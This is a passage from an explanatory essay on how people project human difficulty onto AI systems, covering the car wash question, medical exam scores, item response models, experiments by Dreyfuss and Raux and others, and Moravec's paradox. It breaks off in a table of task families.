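# How far human cognition is a guide to what AI systems can do

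## What does it mean to judge an AI system by human intuition?

To judge an AI system by human intuition is to expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for it, and to interpret its successes and failures as one would a person's. People judge each other from small samples, assuming that a colleague who can explain a tax form can probably read a train timetable, and that an applicant who can't add up a bill probably shouldn't keep the accounts. Applying this habit to AI systems can be called human projection. It affects whether people use these systems sensibly and how they expect the technology to develop. It can lead them to dismiss a capable system because it fails a human-easy task (one most people get right), or to trust a system too much because it passes a human-hard task (one few people get right).

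Early in 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). He should drive, because the car has to get there too. After the post spread, Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that runs a gateway to them. When asked once, 42 recommended walking, and only five recommended driving every time when asked ten times. A polling platform gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose to drive, fewer than one might guess but better than most of the models.

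The car wash question alone is a poor basis for judging large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind these chatbots. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of similar traps, starts from the observation that language models have become highly proficient at complex mathematics and coding. Anyone who predicted their mathematical ability from the car wash question would have badly underestimated it. Some sceptics still took the failure as a verdict on the whole technology. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* quotes one who wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test." (In the Turing test, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.)

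High marks on medical exams can lead to the opposite error. A person who earns them is well on the way to being a doctor, so people may trust a chatbot with similar marks to advise patients. *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing* cites studies in which advanced models scored from 81% to 95% on the United States licensing exam, and *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% on a set of questions drawn from that exam. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they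 would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than they did.

Part of the problem was that people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary details. A good doctor would ask for the rest, but we can't tell from a chatbot's multiple-choice score whether it will do the same.

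The study doesn't directly show overtrust, though, because it measured how well people did, not how much they trusted the chatbot, and participants often ignored a correct suggestion. Anyone who would deploy the system because of its exam scores would be trusting it too much. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at asking questions. But Bean and colleagues found that scores on exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did, so a newer model's higher exam score wouldn't be very reassuring by itself.

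### Why the inference works for people

People's mental abilities are positively correlated, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test tends to do better than average at arithmetic and shape puzzles, though there are many exceptions. The order of difficulty is also mostly the same from person to person, so almost everyone who can do long division can count. Because of these two patterns, a person's answer to one question helps predict how well they would do on many others.

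Item response theory, a family of statistical models that test designers use, puts the inference into a formula. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, every test-taker has one number for ability and every question has one number for difficulty, on the same scale:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is two points higher, and 12% when it is two points lower. It depends on nothing else about the person or the question.

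A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an examiner knows that a candidate has an ability of either 0 or 3 and thinks the two equally likely. She has an easy question (difficulty -1) and a hard one (difficulty 3). At first, the candidate has about a 27% chance of getting the hard question right. Suppose the candidate then gets the easy one wrong. A candidate of ability 3 would do that less than 2% of the time, and a candidate of ability 0 more than a quarter of the time. The examiner should now be about 94% sure that she has the weaker candidate, and the chance of a right answer on the hard question drops to about 8%. If she had instead started with the hard question and the candidate had got it right, the chance of a right answer on the easy one would have risen from 86% to 96%. The sceptic makes the first kind of inference from the car wash, and the optimist makes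 the second from the exam. Both are sound for a human candidate.

Applying the formula to a machine requires two assumptions that people rarely defend. The first is that the machine has a single ability, so that skill at one thing goes with skill at the rest. The second is that each question is as difficult for machines as it is for people. Suppose the easy question has difficulty -1 for people but 4 for a language model. Then a wrong answer should lower the examiner's estimate for the hard question only slightly, from 27% to 24%.

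Wunderlich's results fit the formula poorly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, answered the car wash question correctly in all ten tries, while the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in four of its ten. But ten tries at one question are weaker evidence than ten different questions would be, and a single question can also be a misleading test of people.

Wu and colleagues fitted the one-parameter model to their own data, from 12 language models on 1,145 trap questions. The estimated abilities ranked the language models in much the same order as their plain scores, which is nearly automatic because the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers. They also found that the weaker open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained network) failed largely the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7, the top scorer, had the most unusual set of failures.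 This may mean that the order of difficulty differs even among language models, but a model with fewer failures will overlap less with the others anyway. No people took the test, so the fit can't show whether the order of difficulty for language models matches the order for humans.

### What kind of thing takes the test

A language model predicts text by splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computing a probability for every token that might come next. Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its predictions fit a vast body of writing, and then train it further to be a useful assistant. It produces an answer one token at a time. The question, its answer so far and anything else it takes into account must all fit inside its context window. A user's correction in a chat enters that window but doesn't change the trained numbers.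 This is why, as Marina Danilevsky of IBM explains, a chatbot doesn't learn from its mistakes on the spot.

Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, explain why this helps so much. Theorists have shown that the standard design can't solve many multi-step problems in a single pass through the network, and each written step gives it another pass. The same model can therefore fail a problem when its reasoning is short and solve it when its reasoning is longer. Chris Hay, also of IBM, attributes most of the car wash failures to small models or to models with this reasoning switched off, though Flash Lite doesn't fit well with his claim about size.

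Developers can also turn a language model into an agent, a system that acts, observes the effect and adapts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, builds its prompts and runs tools such as a web browser.

For an AI system, it isn't obvious what counts as the "test-taker" in the formula. A person is the same test-taker in every exam, but an AI's ability number belongs to a model with a particular setting, instructions and tools, and changing any of these may change the number.

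### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, separate competence from performance to deal with cases where a student knows the material but fails out of nerves, or knows nothing but passes by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf define both terms without asking what a machine "knows". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. An auxiliary factor is something other than the capacity under test that makes the system fail, like the student's nerves.

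A model can perform far below its ability on a particular prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials with one structured reasoning prompt, but in only 0% to 30% of trials when the same prompt was part of a longer set of instructions. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models favoured walking to the car wash, but all seven shifted towards driving when the experimenters masked the distance. Wu and colleagues conclude from their own tests that models fail in such cases because the numbers in the question keep them from using common sense they already have.

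This seems to go further than the evidence. Wu and colleagues took cases where a model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, and asked again in other words. With the story stripped away, all four models that they retested answered correctly more than 90% of the time. But in these cases the model had already noticed. The retest left out the cases where a model never raised the problem at all, which made up 31.1% of all questions even for the top scorer. (The benchmark's makers also kept the questions that tripped a strong model, so these rates are not estimates of failure in everyday use.)

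The competence being tested may be the ability to spot an unstated requirement without a hint. If so, a correct answer after a hint doesn't show that the model has it. Much of the dispute is about what counts as ideal conditions. But if someone blames every failure on circumstances, no result can count against the system.

### Two biases

Anthropomorphic bias is crediting an AI system with human capacities without enough evidence. Anthropocentric bias is denying that a system has a capacity because the system fails or succeeds in a way people do not. Both biases can come from assuming that the system works like a person.

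Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, described this common root before chatbots were in wide use. Mueller uses "cognitive anthropomorphism" to mean expecting AI to have the same nature as human intelligence, and takes examples from the image classifiers of the time. Many of these programs had learned a fixed list of 1,000 labels that included more than 100 dog breeds but not "dog". Shown an unfamiliar dog, such a program might output "Chesapeake Bay Retriever". A person who gave that answer would know a lot about dogs, so users may credit the program with a precision it doesn't have. Blurring a picture often badly impaired the classifiers, while people can still make out a figure in a blurred picture, and Mueller warns that mismatches of this sort can lead people to reject useful technology. Mueller's account is a hypothesis in a commentary, not an experimental result, and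 the classifiers are long out of date. Mueller also mentions the view of Bos and colleagues that comparing an AI system to a human can give an effective first guess at how it works.

Someone who guards against one bias can easily fall into the other. Suppose a doctor reads Bean and colleagues and sensibly resolves never again to be impressed by a machine's exam marks. If she then discounts every success as a trick and takes every failure at face value, no result can improve her opinion of the machine, and the car wash example will be enough for her to dismiss it. Millière and Rathkopf think much of the research community leans this way. They argue that researchers who study language models invoke the gap between competence and performance almost exclusively to explain away successes, probably out of a reasonable wish to temper anthropomorphism. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake,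 excusing so many failures as bad prompting that he ends up believing in abilities nobody has observed.

Millière and Rathkopf take their remedy from the philosopher Elliott Sober: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". In practice, this means checking right answers as carefully as wrong ones. Perplexity's model Sonar was one of the 11 that passed when Wunderlich tested each model once. It recommended driving, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

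### Three separate questions

Debates about human intuition and AI tend to conflate what people expect of AI systems, what the systems do, and what forecasters conclude. Researchers can study expectations by asking people, with little need to test machines. To find out whether machines struggle where people struggle, they have to measure how machines perform. Moravec's paradox, the old observation that computers often do well at what people find hard and badly at what people find easy, is a claim about machine performance. Forecasts are a separate matter, since a forecaster's reasoning may or may not rest on everyday intuition.

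An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The 10,000 people in the car wash poll answered the poll's question themselves. Nobody asked them to predict a chatbot's answer, so the poll isn't evidence of what people expect from AI. The public's expectations could also be quite mistaken without affecting a forecaster who works only from measured scores.

That forecaster can also be misled, because the name of a test can introduce a human assumption. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) complained that benchmarks with titles like "reading comprehension" had led to headlines about computers reading better than people, when the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill. AI systems can do far more now than in 2021, but the complaint is about the labels and would apply to stronger systems too. Mitchell also discussed the "first-step fallacy", a term that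 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used for the assumption that an amazing result in one narrow area brings the field that much closer to general intelligence. This is the same inference as in the medical exam example, applied to a whole field of research instead of one candidate.

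## Do people expect AI to find hard what people find hard?

People mostly expect AI to find hard what they find hard, at least in school mathematics, where the evidence is most direct. In *Human Learning about AI*, the paper that coined the term "human projection", Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) paid people to predict which problems ChatGPT would solve. Participants gave ChatGPT lower chances on problems that were harder for people, but ChatGPT did about equally well at every level of difficulty. It is less clear how much these expectations affect what people do with AI, and the experiments on that question don't obviously agree.

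### Predicting ChatGPT's marks

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems, ranging from fourth grade to high school, from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren. To measure how hard each problem is for people, they gave it to about 40 adults on average and took the share who got it wrong. They also gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. But ChatGPT failed about one in five problems at every level of difficulty, including problems that nearly all the adults solved. A problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

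In a further experiment in December 2023, participants each worked through ten of the problems. For each problem, 222 participants also stated the chance that a random person who had attempted it had got it right, and 911 stated the chance that ChatGPT had. They could earn a little more by predicting accurately. Neither group heard about the other. Had they known that the study compared humans with machines, they might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

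Participants in both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people failing a problem, the predicted chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT (slopes of -0.65 and -0.32). Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and about 65% on the hardest, but its actual success rate was around 80% on both. Their average prediction for ChatGPT on these school mathematics problems was 80%, which was almost exactly right, but they were wrong about which problems it would fail.

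One might conclude from the shallower slope that people only half apply human difficulty to a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux suspect that something else is going on. Participants thought ChatGPT was much better at mathematics than the average person, and somebody very good at mathematics gets most school problems right, hard ones included. When the researchers picked out the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, the slope for people was -0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT. So participants may simply have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is good at mathematics. (This is only suggestive, because anyone who gives high answers to everything will have a shallow slope.)

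### How much one mistake counts

Someone who thinks this way will also learn from ChatGPT's mistakes as if a person had made them. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the reasoning with an item response model. A small example with the one-parameter formula shows how much the difficulty of the failed item matters. Suppose an observer thinks that a test-taker's ability is either +1 or -1 and that the two are equally likely. The test-taker then fails an item of difficulty -2, which is easy. Someone of ability +1 would fail it 4.7% of the time, and someone of ability -1 would fail it 26.9% of the time. If the item has difficulty +2 instead, the failure rates are 73.1% and 95.3%. By Bayes' rule:

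P(high ability, after failing the easy item) = 0.047/(0.047 + 0.269) = 0.15

P(high ability, after failing the hard item) = 0.731/(0.731 + 0.953) = 0.43

The observer learns much more from the easy mistake than from the hard one. Before either mistake, she would have given the test-taker a 50% chance of getting another item of difficulty 0 right. She would lower that to 34% after the easy mistake and to 47% after the hard one.

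Now suppose the test-taker is a machine for which both items have a difficulty of 0. Failing either one should then leave a 0.27 probability of high ability, so an observer who goes by human difficulty overreacts to the easy mistake and underreacts to the hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux allow for people who do this only in part, by treating the difficulty an observer has in mind as a weighted average:

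perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 - λ) × AI difficulty

With λ at 1, the observer uses human difficulty alone and arrives at 0.15 and 0.43. With λ at 0, she arrives at 0.27 both times. With λ at 0.5, she arrives at 0.19 and 0.36.

To test whether people update like this, the researchers had participants predict success on a hard problem, showed them a result on a different problem, and asked for a new prediction. The expected pattern appeared for both ChatGPT and people. Participants raised their predictions more after ChatGPT solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. The effect of difficulty was fairly small after failures, however. Each additional point of human difficulty reduced the drop in predictions by 0.076 percentage points, whereas after successes it increased the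 rise by 0.164 percentage points. The easy and hard problems that participants saw ChatGPT fail were about 68 points apart in difficulty, so failing an easy one lowered predictions by only about five percentage points more than failing a hard one.

### All or nothing

If people assume a machine has a single level of ability, they will struggle to believe that it can be better than humans at hard problems and worse at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove a version of this in a model where a manager decides whether to use AI for each of two kinds of task. A manager who fully projects human difficulty onto AI never settles on using it for just one kind, even when that would be best. If he sees the AI beat people at one kind, he concludes that it has more ability than they do and must beat them at the other kind too. He ends up using it for everything or for nothing, and if he uses it for nothing,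 he never sees the results that might change his mind.

They tested this in August 2024 with problems of two colours. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices, each time giving a problem to a person or to the AI and then seeing whether their pick had solved it. Then, for more money, they chose whether people or the AI should do ten blue problems, and made the same choice for ten green ones. The best choice was people for blue and the AI for green, which gets 14.4 of the 20 problems right on average. Using the AI for everything gets 13.2, and using people for everything gets 10.1.

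Making an AI look human seems to encourage people to expect human patterns from it. Some participants dealt with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers as chatbots do. Others dealt with a "black box" that the researchers described without reference to humans. Among participants who dealt with Morgan, 34% used the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% of those who dealt with the black box.

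These percentages come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux thought participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they told the next sample that blue problems were at grade-school level and green ones at high-school level. Testing this explanation on new people was reasonable, but a larger sample would have been more convincing. The black box also lowered participants' expectations of the AI in general, which could reduce over-adoption without any change in projection, but the difference remained when the researchers controlled for expectations.

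Of the people who dealt with Morgan, 55% made the best choice. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI should never settle on that choice, so most participants apparently projected only in part or learned not to over the 60 rounds. Those who over-adopted lost little, about one problem in 20.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People may also expect an AI to misunderstand things the way a person would. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that staff have checked, so its advice is good, but it sometimes answers a different question than the parent asked. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the mistake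 of explaining installation.

The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges like this, in which other parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable. Then 905 people who were parents or wanted to be each read three exchanges in which Dewey had been helpful, followed by two failures, either both reasonable or both unreasonable. The unreasonable failures reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles. After reasonable failures 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% after unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. That is about 15 people against 6, so the evidence on use is weak.

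Both groups judged the same chatbot, so they can't both have been right about how good it is, though each may have been reasonable given what it had seen. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that most of Dewey's answers were very useful and that its odd mistakes were a poor guide to the rest, but someone who had seen only those five exchanges couldn't have known that.

People may be better at predicting AI mistakes in vision. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people could often predict when and how an AI would misclassify an image. Poor light, blur and distance make detection harder for these systems, as they do for people, and the paper suggests that people might more readily forgive an AI for missing someone under such conditions. But it also cites image mistakes that puzzle people, including the kind Mueller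 described.

### One ability or many?

The all-or-nothing argument depends on people assuming that an AI has a single level of ability across all tasks. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. In January 2023, 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems that were roughly as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so any difference between the estimates for human and AI partners came from the participants' expectations.

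On average, participants who never saw their partner's real scores expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher than themselves, and another person only 0.8 points higher. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's, so they weren't quite projecting a human pattern of abilities onto it. Kelly and colleagues concluded that people see an AI's abilities as highly correlated. People may assume a single general ability in machines even more readily than in each other.

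Feedback only partly corrected participants' estimates. Those who saw the real scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and only slowly after that. At the end they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people who had done equally well.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found that people are more careful when they have only one answer to go on. They collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. A participant first stated how likely a language model was to answer some question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question, and could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't revise it at all. (The researchers therefore went looking for pairs that would change people's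 minds, so the full collection contains more of these than a random one would.)

A score out of 12 is much stronger evidence than a single answer, so this need not conflict with the trivia study. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as closer to ability in physics than to ability in literature. If so, the single-ability assumption applies fairly well within a field and less well across fields.

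### Why a better model can do worse in use

People decide what to use a model for, and these decisions affect how well it performs in practice. Vafa and colleagues capture this with what they call human-deployed performance:

human-deployed performance of model f = Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of people's use of the model that goes to question x. An ordinary benchmark has a fixed mix of questions, so a model that answers more of them correctly always scores higher. In human-deployed performance, the mix depends on what people believe about the model, so a better model can score lower if it leads people to use it more for questions it gets wrong.

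Their example has two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Users soon learn to use the weaker model only for arithmetic, so it is always right. They see the stronger one solve advanced calculus and trust it with all of mathematics. If they then ask it equal numbers of questions from the three areas, it is wrong a third of the time, so they get more wrong answers than the weaker model's users even though their model can do everything the weaker one can.

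Whether this happens with real models is harder to establish. Vafa and colleagues used the survey to train BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict how people's confidence would change. They then scored eight language models on how well people's estimated confidence matched each model's right and wrong answers. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, but the worst (0.379) for a user who insists on 99%.

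Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for that is weak. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated them from only 500 pairs of questions. The way the score works is a bigger problem. At this threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, and the researchers then rescale the total to keep it between zero and one. The result almost entirely measures how confident people were about the questions the model got wrong, and GPT-4 gets almost no credit for getting fewer questions wrong. The people in the study also didn't choose which model to use for which task. A better model can do worse in use, as the calculus example shows, but these scores aren't evidence that GPT-4 did.

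### Predicting what an AI would choose

Some decisions have no right answer, such as how much to give to a stranger or how much to bet. People who hand such decisions to an AI need to know what it would choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 Americans make nine choices with real money at stake, and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on average for a human user. The chatbot's choices came from GPT-4o, which had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

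People wrongly predicted that GPT-4o would choose much as people do. When they could share 100 tokens with a stranger, they gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In a bet with a 35% chance of tripling the stake, they risked 32 tokens out of 100 and predicted that GPT-4o would risk 36, but it risked only 12. He and colleagues place each average prediction on a scale from 0 (the average human choice) to 1 (GPT-4o's choice), and the predictions for all nine problems fell between 0.08 and 0.20.

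Participants also expected the AI to share their own tastes. When one participant gave away ten more tokens than another, their prediction of what the AI would give was about 3.5 tokens higher on average. People who were generous in the other sharing problems also predicted more generosity in one they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer. In September 2025 the researchers ran the experiment again with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's. The link between a person's own choice and their prediction was about as strong as before. In this respect, people seem to treat an AI much as they treat a stranger, though their predictions about strangers were much more accurate.

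He and colleagues also model how such misjudgements affect delegation, and here too an improvement in the AI can do harm. In their model, a person can delegate a decision to an AI, spend effort looking into it, or make the same default choice every time. Suppose she loses 1 unit on average by making the default choice, more than that by looking into the decision, and the square of the AI's bias by delegating, but she notices only half of any bias. She will avoid an AI with a bias of 2.1, because she expects to lose 1.05², or about 1.10, by delegating to it. She will make the default choice instead and lose 1. She will delegate to an AI with a bias of 1.9, because she expects to lose only about 0.90, but she will actually lose 3.61, so the less biased AI leaves her far worse off.

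### An experiment that found no clear difference

If mistakes on easy tasks damage an AI's reputation more than mistakes on hard ones, people should be less willing to pay for an AI that fails at easy tasks than for one that fails at hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction, which the researchers had preregistered. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The researchers had the tool make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

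More errors led to lower bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and people who had seen them on hard diagrams bid 25, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.161).

The effect may have been too small to detect. Anthis and colleagues chose a sample that could reliably pick up a difference of about five cents. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered people's estimates by about five percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. With a reward of 50 cents, five percentage points are worth two and a half cents. The comparison is rough because the two tasks are very different, but Anthis and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size.

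Another, less obvious explanation comes from the item response model itself. Suppose the observer from the worked example now sees both items, and the test-taker fails the easy one and passes the hard one. Someone of ability +1 would do this with probability 0.047 × 0.269, and someone of ability -1 with probability 0.269 × 0.047, so she should still think the two abilities equally likely. The probabilities are also equal if the test-taker passes the easy item and fails the hard one (0.953 × 0.731 for each ability). The evidence from failing the easy item and the evidence from passing the hard one cancel out exactly. This always happens in the one-parameter model when observers have seen the same items, because only the number of right answers affects the ability estimate.

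Dreyfuss and Raux showed each participant a single result, on either an easy or a hard problem. Anthis and colleagues showed everyone the same ten diagrams, so a tool that failed the simple ones had also succeeded on the complex ones. A person who fully projected human difficulty onto the tool, and reasoned as the model describes, would have bid the same whether the tool failed the simple diagrams or the complex ones. People don't do this arithmetic in their heads, and in more elaborate item response models the failures and successes don't cancel exactly. But if human projection predicts the bids, they aren't evidence against it. They are stronger evidence against the idea Anthis and colleagues set out to test, that people pay less for a tool whose errors seem unpredictable.

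Their explanation is that people care about whether they can tell what a tool is good for, as well as whether it resembles a person. A calculator is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do. In the experiment, the errors followed a simple pattern in both conditions, so participants could learn it in either one. If some did, they may have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, which would hardly change the average bid.

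Two other results suggest that easy errors did have some effect. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' expectations of how useful AI would be more than errors on hard ones did (p = 0.036). People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. That second result is exploratory and needs a fresh test, but we would expect it if people judge a system by comparing it with humans when they know little else about it.

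### What depends on old models

Several of these results depend on how particular models behaved, and those models are now old. The ChatGPT version that failed a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty dates from August 2023, and newer models are far better at mathematics. If one of them solved all 414 problems, predictions that fell as problems got harder for people would still be wrong, but only because they were too low for the hard problems. In the experiment with blue and green problems, using such a model for everything would be the best choice instead of a mistake. GPT-4's ranking among eight models from around 2023 is also of historical interest. He and colleagues say that newer models may well make choices closer to what people expect.

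People's expectations don't depend on the model in the same way. Participants predicted that ChatGPT would do worse on hard problems before they had seen it attempt any, and those in the survey by Vafa et al. were judging hypothetical models. He et al. expect people to keep projecting their own tastes onto AI after current systems are replaced. If a generous person and a stingy one predict different answers from the same AI to the same prompt, at least one of them must be wrong, however good the AI is.

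But people's expectations may also change. The trivia study took place about two months after ChatGPT came out, when few people had much experience of such systems. Vafa and colleagues warn that the way people generalise could shift as they understand language models better. So far the evidence is mixed. In January 2025, He and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more made better predictions about it, but there were hints in the bidding experiment that people who follow news about AI react less to mistakes on easy tasks. The two findings concern different skills, and people could plausibly learn what an AI can do sooner than what it would choose.

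Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call human projection an error. Someone who knows nothing about a new system needs a first guess, and assuming that what is hard for people will be hard for the system provides one for every task. A user who instead learned about each task separately would avoid some mistakes, but might take so long that she missed out on a useful tool. Whether the guess is good depends on how closely the difficulty of tasks for AI follows their difficulty for people, which researchers have to measure by testing the systems themselves.

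## Are the tasks that are hard for people also hard for AI?

Among tasks of the same kind, the ones that are harder for people are often harder for AI too. Language models fail more often on long sums and long anagrams than on short ones. Human difficulty is a much worse guide when we compare different kinds of task, and even within one kind it doesn't tell us how hard a task has to be before a model starts making mistakes. Many mistakes that look strange to people have fairly ordinary causes in how these systems work. Some weaknesses have disappeared within months, so any list of things AI can't do should say when it was written.

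### Moravec's paradox

The best-known claim that machines reverse the human order of difficulty comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, had made a related point about self-knowledge in 1986, writing that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the idea as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

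These aren't quite the same claim. Moravec compared particular skills, and according to a short forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, he probably meant that reasoning needs little computation and perception needs a lot. People now use the term differently. Minsky's remark is about how people notice the mental processes that work badly and overlook the complicated ones that work well, so how hard a task feels is a poor measure of how much the brain is doing. Pinker's slogan is false taken literally, since many problems are easy for both people and AI.

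Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so efficient that they feel effortless. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and we are still bad at it. An engineer copying human vision therefore has to reproduce a far more refined mechanism than one copying human chess. This supports only half of Pinker's slogan. It gives a reason to expect effortless skills to be hard to build, but not to expect difficult skills to be easy to build, because a skill could be new to evolution and still be hard in itself.

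The argument also assumes that engineers must understand how a skill works before they can build it into a machine. That was reasonable in 1988, but a modern image classifier learns from examples, without anyone describing how people see. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, and people stopped using computer vision as an example of the paradox.

Moravec's paradox holds that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for computers, and vice versa. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects mainly that nobody has tested this on a fair sample of tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both. Researchers rarely discuss such tasks, because they are either too easy to be interesting or hopelessly hard, and focus instead on tasks where people and machines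 differ.

If researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, or the reverse, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI can seem negatively correlated even when they are positively correlated across all tasks. Suppose that of 1,000 tasks, 400 are easy for both people and AI, 400 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for AI. The correlation is then 0.6. If researchers discuss all 200 mismatched tasks, but only 20 of the tasks that are easy for both and 20 that are hard for both, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is -0.67.

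This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. But the 200 mismatched tasks still mislead anyone who judges AI by what people find hard. How much that matters depends on how often people run into those tasks, which we can't learn from a list of famous examples.

Narayanan suggests that a better question is whether a task belongs to a closed domain with fixed rules. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn at once who won each, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate verdicts on which were good. He also warns against taking comfort from the paradox about robots, since a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as it did in vision.

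### Five kinds of task

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, measured how closely a task's difficulty for AI matches its difficulty for people. They tested 32 models from the GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and BLOOM (an open scientific project) families. For each of five kinds of task, they looked for a feature that makes items harder for people.

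| Task family | What the model had to do | Measure of human difficulty | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries | 3,142 |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | 1,570 |
| Locality | Name the largest city within some distance of another | How obscure the city is | 2,341 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's judgements of difficulty | about 1,540 |
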